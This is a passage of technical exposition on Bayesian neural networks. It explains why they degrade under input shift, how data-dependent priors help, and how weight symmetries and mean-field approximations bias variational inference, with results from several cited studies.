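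Bayesian networks can lose much more accuracy than a single trained network when test images differ from the training images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a ResNet-20 sampled with HMC was about five percentage points more accurate than a single trained network. On heavily pixelated versions, it was 44% accurate and the single network 69%. Izmailov and colleagues found similar reversals in smaller networks. Among convolutional networks trained on MNIST and tested on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian ones were almost 20 points less accurate than a single trained network. On foggy or brightened digits, a Bayesian network with Laplace weights did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten trained networks stayed above 90%.

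Black pixels are only the simplest example. Suppose that some weighted sum of the input values is the same for every training example:

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_m x_m = c₀.

Suppose all training inputs satisfy the same linear relation, and the first-layer weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance. The matching combination of each unit's weights and bias then keeps its prior distribution after training, so inputs that break the relation can disturb the prediction. In convolutional networks, the same argument applies to relations among the pixels within each small patch that a filter covers.

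Izmailov and colleagues checked this by finding the directions in which the MNIST training images vary most and least. Along the directions of least variation, the sampled first-layer weights of the Bayesian network followed the prior almost exactly, while those of an ordinarily trained network were close to zero. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected the Bayesian average and the trained network about equally. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation harmed the Bayesian average but hardly affected the trained network.

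The same problem can arise even when the type of input doesn't change, if the training set is very small. Fifty MNIST images constrain at most 50 of the 785 directions in the space of a hidden unit's 784 incoming weights and bias. The prior remains exactly unchanged along the other 735 or more, although new digits vary in many of those directions. The table gives the test accuracy of fully connected networks.

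| Training images | Single trained network | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

The Bayesian network has no evidence about the corner pixels, which could justify some uncertainty when they change, but the amount depends on the prior. Independent weights with equal variances make a random function as sensitive to a corner pixel as to a central one. Few modellers believe this about digits, and the images remain easy to recognise when the corners change. Exact calculation would not remove the problem, so the fault lies in the induced prior.

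Changing the shape of the weight prior helped only partly. Student-t priors matched or beat a single trained network on digits that were rotated, shifted or otherwise geometrically transformed. But Izmailov and colleagues tried four families of priors, and none solved the problem for Gaussian noise, brightness or fog. Cold posteriors helped with some kinds of noise but made other results worse.

Their own remedy changes the prior variance direction by direction. If C is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, centred on zero, each first-layer unit gets incoming weights from

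N(0, αC + εI),

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance c, the prior variance is αc + ε. For pixels that never change, it is only ε, so these weights stay close to zero. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

This prior improved accuracy on most types of damaged image, both for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian networks became competitive with ensembles of trained networks, but were still less accurate than even a single trained network on images with altered contrast. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the prior alone helped little, and Izmailov and colleagues also had to constrain the sum of each filter's weights.

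The new prior also assumes that weights should be larger along input directions that vary more, which can be wrong. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct digit in every training image but not in the test images. These pixels varied widely in training, so the new prior gave them large weights. The fully connected network's accuracy was 87.0% with the new prior and 90.8% with the isotropic Gaussian.

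### How symmetries mislead approximations

Permutations and sign flips do not affect exact predictions, but they create equivalent peaks in the posterior that can make a single Gaussian approximation inaccurate.

In *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets*, Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues compare one Gaussian with an equal mixture of its N reordered copies. Both give identical predictions and fit the data equally well, but the mixture has a higher evidence lower bound, the objective that variational methods maximise. The difference is ln N if the copies do not overlap, because the mixture's density near each peak is then 1/N of the single Gaussian's, and zero if all copies coincide.

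The single Gaussian therefore loses less when its copies overlap, which happens when the units have identical or zero-centred weights. This biases the objective towards such solutions. The loss is at most ln N, which is about 408 for five hidden layers of 32 units. Kurle and colleagues trained a network of this size on 128 data points, so the largest possible loss was 3.2 per point. They propose, but do not prove, that this bias causes most weights in variational networks to collapse to the prior.

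In their experiment, the standard variational network badly underfitted a wavy curve. They then added fixed random connections that bypass each layer's activation. Because these connections stay fixed, reordering the units changes the function, so the symmetry disappears. The new network fitted the data well, but the added connections also change which functions are likely under the prior and may make training easier. This one small example therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the symmetry.

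Gelberg and colleagues show more directly how a single Gaussian can be a poor approximation. They fitted one to a mixture of two equal peaks, each with standard deviation 1. When the peaks were more than about five apart, the fitted Gaussian was centered on one of them. When they were closer, it was centered midway between them and had a larger variance.

The midpoint between two equivalent weight settings can produce quite a different function. In the two-unit tanh network, swapping the units moves the weight vector by a distance of 3.1. Halfway between the two settings, both units have incoming weight 0.25, bias −0.1 and outgoing weight 1.15. From x = −1 to x = 2, the original function falls, whereas the function at the midpoint rises from −0.67 to 0.97.

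An approximation is less likely to settle there when there are more data, because data sharpen the peaks and the threshold grows in proportion to the peaks' standard deviation. Adding hidden units increases the risk, and Gelberg and colleagues prove that wide networks with one hidden layer have equivalent peaks close together. Averaging over all orderings, as described earlier, is impractical, so they estimate the resulting change in the objective from a random sample of orderings. They report better predictions and a higher objective than with the standard method.

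Mean-field approximations, which give every weight an independent distribution, have a further problem that involves redundancy but not permutations. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) studies networks of any fixed depth, with N(0, I) weight priors and each layer's sums divided by the square root of its width. For odd activations such as tanh and a Gaussian likelihood, it proves that the best mean-field approximation converges to the prior over functions as the width grows, whatever the data. This extends the collapse described earlier for linear networks. The exact posterior, which approaches that of the limiting Gaussian process, does fit the data.

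The linear network with slope (1/√M) Σ uₘvₘ shows what goes wrong. If all weights are independent, the average slope can differ from zero only if the average weights do. Moving it to 1 costs at least √M in the KL penalty, which is 10 for 100 units and 100 for 10,000. An approximation with correlated weights could leave every mean at zero and every variance at 1, and give each unit's two weights a correlation of 1/√M. The average slope would again be 1, but the penalty would be

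−(M/2) ln(1 − 1/M),

or about 0.5 at either width. Mean-field methods exclude the weak correlations through which the exact posterior stores what the data say about the slope. Since the possible gain from fitting a fixed dataset is limited, a penalty of √M eventually outweighs it.

The proof for tanh networks is similar. With an odd activation and zero-centred incoming weights, a hidden unit's average output is zero. To change the average function, the approximation must shift the means of both incoming and outgoing weights, and the division by √M weakens the effect. The approximation's KL penalty cannot exceed a bound that does not depend on the width, because otherwise the prior would score better. The average function therefore approaches the prior's average of zero at least as fast as 1/√M.

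Coker and colleagues trained such networks on two observations, −1 and 1. With more than about 1,000 hidden units, the average prediction stayed within roughly 0.01 of zero. Test error also rose with width on the concrete strength data and several other datasets. The theoretical bounds are too loose to cover networks of the usual size, and they weaken as the dataset grows. A network with two hidden layers must be 1,000 times wider to keep the same guarantee with ten times as much data.

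The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks. A ReLU unit has a positive average output that depends on the input, so shifting the mean of every outgoing weight by 1/√M can change the average function at a total penalty of only ½. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that a mean-field ReLU network with about four million units could still fit. On their other datasets, wider ReLU networks also fitted worse, but it was not always clear that the predictions were returning to the prior.
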